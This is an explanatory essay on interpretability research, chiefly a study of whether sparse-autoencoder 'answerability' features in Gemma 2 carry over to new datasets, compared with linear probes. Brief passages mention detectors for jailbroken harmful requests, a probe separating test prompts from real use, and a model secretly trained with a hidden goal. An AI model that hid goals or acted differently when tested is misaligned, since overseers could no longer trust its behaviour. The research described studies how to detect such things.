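PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is how much more likely one token becomes once another is known. For *Grundlage*, the parts of the log-probability are how common *lage* is, how much *und* adds, and how much *Gr* adds after that. In both models studied, probes recovered the frequency part most easily and did much worse on the PMI parts than on the complete log-probabilities, especially for trigrams. A model's internal activity can therefore appear to track trigram probabilities when it largely tracks how common the last token is.

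Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, give a reason to expect sudden changes even without a warm-up. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each with its own statistics that the model had to infer from the sequence. The loss repeatedly stalled at the level achievable with a shorter context, then dropped. For a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the gradient, which drives learning, shrinks towards zero at these partial solutions as the sequence length and the weights grow without limit. But their models inferred new patterns from each sequence, whereas *Grundlage* is a fact about German stored in the weights. Their theory also concerns jumps that lower the loss, so it does not explain a connection that leaves the loss almost unchanged.

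*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) offers the closest comparison at the level of circuits. Chang and Bergen searched for small sets of parameters that reproduce a model's two-token predictions, and found them mainly in the first layer's MLP. These subnetworks survived long after the full model's predictions had improved beyond two-token statistics. Their match to those statistics peaked more than 2,000 steps after the full model's, and reproducing the same behaviour took more parameters later in training. Simple circuits can therefore persist and keep changing after they stop being visible in the model's output, as the account of the German circuit requires. A researcher could investigate whether later circuits build on them by ablating the two-token subnetwork at successive checkpoints and checking whether predictions from longer contexts come to depend on it.

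## Testing whether sparse autoencoder features carry over to new data

Heindrich's second interpretability project began as another search for circuits, this time the ones that activate the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2024 he applied for $11,000 through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, with $8,000 for three months' salary and $3,000 for computing. Researchers usually work out what an SAE feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. Heindrich argued that this can produce explanations that are too broad or wrong, and he wanted to trace what causes a feature to activate. He wrote that the project was most likely to fail if the circuits were too distributed or ran through features nobody could interpret.

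Nanda had suggested that he apply, and explained his support in a public comment. Nanda considered SAEs one of the most promising areas of the field, and hoped that circuits would clarify features whose top examples were ambiguous. He warned that the question was open-ended and might not produce results, but called the application a "pretty obvious accept" at that price.

Heindrich used Google's Gemma 2 models and collected data on cybersecurity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias and answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the given text or from what the model knows. He found features that seemed to track each topic, then looked for the circuits behind them with attribution patching, which quickly approximates the effect of copying activations from one run to another. In all four areas the circuits were spread over many components, as he had feared.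 The features were also inconsistent, working on some examples of a topic but not others.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether "answerability" features still track answerability on new data. There is little point in tracing the causes of such a feature if it does not track answerability.

### What an SAE feature computes

The SAEs came from Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released a large free collection in *Gemma Scope*. Training it took more than a fifth of the computing that went into GPT-3. For a residual stream vector x, each SAE computes a list of feature activations f and a rebuilt vector x̂:

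z = W_enc x + b_enc

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder gives each feature i a raw score z_i. The activation function, JumpReLU, leaves the score alone if it is above the feature's own threshold θ_i and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 2, for example, a score of 2.1 stays at 2.1 and a score of 1.9 becomes 0. The decoder then adds up one fixed direction per feature, scaled by that feature's activation. Training minimises

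‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

which penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and charges λ for every feature in use. Nothing in this formula refers to concepts. The hope is that features will match concepts anyway, because most concepts are relevant only occasionally.

Before the threshold, a feature's score is just z_i = w_i · x + b_i, where w_i is its row of the encoder matrix. To turn the feature into a detector, Heindrich and colleagues fitted a slope s and an intercept c:

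s·z_i + c = (s·w_i) · x + (s·b_i + c)

This is a linear probe whose direction the SAE has already fixed. An ordinary probe can have any direction, including w_i, so with enough training data it should do at least as well on new data of the same kind.

The probe may do worse on different data. Suppose the model stores two numbers: u, which is 1 when information is missing, and v, which is 1 when the passage and the question are on different topics. In the training set, both are 1 for unanswerable questions and 0 for the rest, with some noise, so the best probe adds them. In a new dataset, the unanswerable questions have u = 1 and v = 0, and the answerable ones have u = 0 and v = 1. The sum is now 1 for every question, so the probe can't distinguish the two kinds. A feature that depends only on u still classifies every question correctly, while one that depends only on v gets them all wrong.

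Heindrich and colleagues also tested the features after applying the threshold. They found fewer useful features because many were inactive, but the overall results were similar.

### Five sets of questions

They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, which Google had trained further to follow instructions. It must have been the 9-billion-parameter model, because that is the only size for which Lieberum and colleagues list SAEs trained on an instruction-tuned version. The SAEs had about 131,000 features each and were applied to the residual stream at layers 20 and 31 of 42.

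Heindrich and colleagues took their training data from SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. Using 2,000 examples, they recorded every feature's activation at the last token of the prompt and kept the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They then used these features as detectors on four other datasets, keeping the slope and intercept fitted on SQuAD. For comparison, they trained linear probes on SQuAD ten times, each with a different random sample.

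They built two of the datasets themselves. In one, the model reads a few equations and is asked to complete another. It can complete "n / v =" when given n = 53 and v = 90, but it cannot complete "n * t =" when given only n = 17 and u = 38, because t has no value. The results below are for layer 31.

| Dataset | Test examples | Why some questions have no answer | Best features found on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
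| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage lacks the answer | Accuracy of about 0.8 |
| IDK | 484 | The passage lacks the answer | A few match the linear probe |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with the passage from a similar example | Close to chance |
| Equation | 2,000 | A variable has no value | Several do well |
| Celebrity | 600 | The question asks the age of a made-up person | A few do well, but the linear probe does badly |

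The linear probes reached about 0.9 on SQuAD. Picking the best of 131,000 features could inflate that feature's score only slightly, because if every feature performed at chance on 2,000 examples, the best would score about 55%.

Elsewhere, neither method was reliable. In a later abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich and colleagues say that how well the features transferred ranged from almost random to better than the probes. Results were generally worse at layer 20, especially on Celebrity. The ten linear probes pointed in very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the new datasets varied widely, so a single trained probe is weak evidence about how probes generalise. Both methods were less reliable on new kinds of question, but rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to either.

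Some of the unevenness may come from the fixed cut-off. If a feature's scores on SQuAD are around 1 for answerable questions and 3 for unanswerable ones, the fitted cut-off will be near 2. If its scores on equations are 4 and 6, the feature still ranks every pair correctly, but its accuracy is 50% because every score is above the cut-off. Reporting how often an unanswerable question outscores an answerable one would show whether the feature no longer distinguishes the two or its scores have merely shifted.

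### Bad features or a bad search?

Heindrich and colleagues then searched each dataset separately and found a feature for each with over 80% accuracy. The SAE therefore has useful features for BoolQ and Celebrity that a search on SQuAD misses. Their main criticism of standard practice is that researchers look for a feature on one dataset and assume it represents the concept.

A better search might still not find a general answerability feature, because each dataset could have its own narrow one. For instance, a feature that responds to famous names would do well on Celebrity without tracking answerability. In his closing report on the grant, Heindrich wrote that no feature reliably beat the probes on all the new datasets. But he had shortlisted features on one dataset at a time, which might have excluded a moderately good general feature. A more direct test would choose the feature that does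 best on four datasets together, try it on the fifth, and repeat this with each dataset held out in turn. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a test of this kind for linear probes on newer models.

Heindrich and colleagues also tested combinations of features. There are more than eight billion possible pairs, so they built groups step by step, adding each of the 500 best single features to each of the 50 best groups so far. Larger groups did better on SQuAD, but on new data they did no better than the best single feature, and sometimes worse. This is to be expected if the search adds whatever helps on SQuAD, including features that fit only its quirks.

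Training on BoolQ could make results on other datasets much worse. BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all paired with mismatched passages, so a detector can succeed on BoolQ by identifying the mismatch.

The study covers one model and one family of SAEs. Heindrich and colleagues tried unofficial SAEs for a Llama model but found no good answerability features, and the best features in the smaller Gemma 2 2B reached only about 70%. They also didn't test whether switching a feature off changed Gemma's answers, although Heindrich had run that kind of test on the German neuron. A feature can predict a model's behaviour without causing it, so *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses both ablation (switching a feature off) and steering (artificially strengthening it).

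Heindrich concluded that SAE research needs to test features on data unlike the data used to find them. He and his colleagues also want a way to predict which features will generalise. They suspect that some fail to do so partly because of the training objective and feature splitting, in which an SAE breaks one concept into several narrower features. Heindrich thinks abstract concepts are harder for SAEs than the grammatical ones researchers usually study. The study cannot confirm this because it did not run the same tests on a simpler concept.

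### Failures on simpler and more practical tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a larger study from the same year, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler concept. They found a feature that detects the phrase "living room" in English text and measured its AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Shifting the cut-off does not affect this measure. The AUC was 0.99 on English but 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The search had found a feature that seemed ideal, but the feature was too narrow to carry over to French.

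That was one of eight tasks on which they changed the language, the style or the kind of example. Ordinary linear probes usually held up better under these changes than probes on SAE features. On 113 tasks without such changes, they tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help a researcher who always picked the method that did best on validation data. The researcher would have picked SAE probes on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the final tests.

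Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result on a practical task, detecting harmful requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). They trained detectors on harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on new datasets with new jailbreaks. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. Detectors using small groups of SAE features were nearly perfect on the familiar data but did less well on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

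They used the same model as Heindrich and colleagues and found a flaw in its original SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues had trained these on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Training the SAEs further on real chats made the best single feature much better at detecting harmful requests, though still worse than a linear probe. The answerability study used the original SAEs, so it may understate how well better SAEs could perform.

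The linear probes' success also contrasts with their poor results on Celebrity. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues trained on several kinds of jailbreak and removed misleading cues, whereas the answerability probes were trained only on SQuAD. SAEs helped them remove these cues. For example, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions.

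### Why a feature might latch on to a cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity itself can favour such cues. Their simplified model uses an older penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute activations. If the features' directions are at right angles, the best activation for a signal of strength h is

sign(h) × max(|h| − λ/2, 0)

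so anything weaker than λ/2 disappears. Let λ be 1. A cue that always takes the same form, such as the word "wait", might have a strength of 1 along a single direction, and it survives with an activation of 0.5. Reasoning takes many forms. If its total strength is also 1 but spread over 100 directions, each gets about 0.1, and nearly all of it vanishes. Answerability could suffer in the same way, since a missing variable and an unknown actor have little in common on the surface.

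Ma and colleagues then tested features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting even small effects. For 248 of the features that passed this test, they had another language model write non-reasoning text that would activate the feature, and reword real reasoning so that it would not. None of the 248 met their standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

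The insertion test is strong evidence that many of these features respond largely to particular words. The second test is harder to judge because the language model had up to ten attempts to break each feature, so a useful but imperfect detector could fail. Running the same test on features whose meaning is well established would show how often the test rejects good ones. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model could represent reasoning across many features. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives an example with a different concept. In a small Gemma 3 model, a linear probe could distinguish test prompts from real use, but no single SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction, where 1 would be a perfect match.

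### Do these tests measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions Nanda and his team drew from their results. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts, a detector built from a few of those parts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so a failure counts more against interpretability in general than against SAEs. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of many results taken together, and that a large gap between SAEs and probes still suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

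Marks's objection applies to answerability too. A perfect SAE might have separate features for "the passage does not mention this", "this variable has no value" and "this person is unknown", and each would correctly stay inactive on the other datasets. The study therefore cannot distinguish a poor SAE from a model that has no single concept of answerability. It does show that the label "unanswerable question" for the best SQuAD features would have been wrong on BoolQ.

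Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a detector may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, with a language model as the judge. On two of the tasks that changed between training and testing, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the AUC had dropped on the new data. A commenter on the DeepMind post proposed predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a label people chose. For answerability, that would mean predicting when Gemma declines to answer.

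Nanda had become much less optimistic about SAEs since he backed the grant. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he had once thought they could be a game changer but now considered them a fairly useful tool that had received too much attention. He still rated them highly for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. In one exercise, researchers with access to an SAE were the quickest to discover a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. That December, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical results. He now prefers linear probes for concepts that researchers can already define and illustrate with examples. Answerability is such a concept, but the probes in Heindrich's study were unreliable too.
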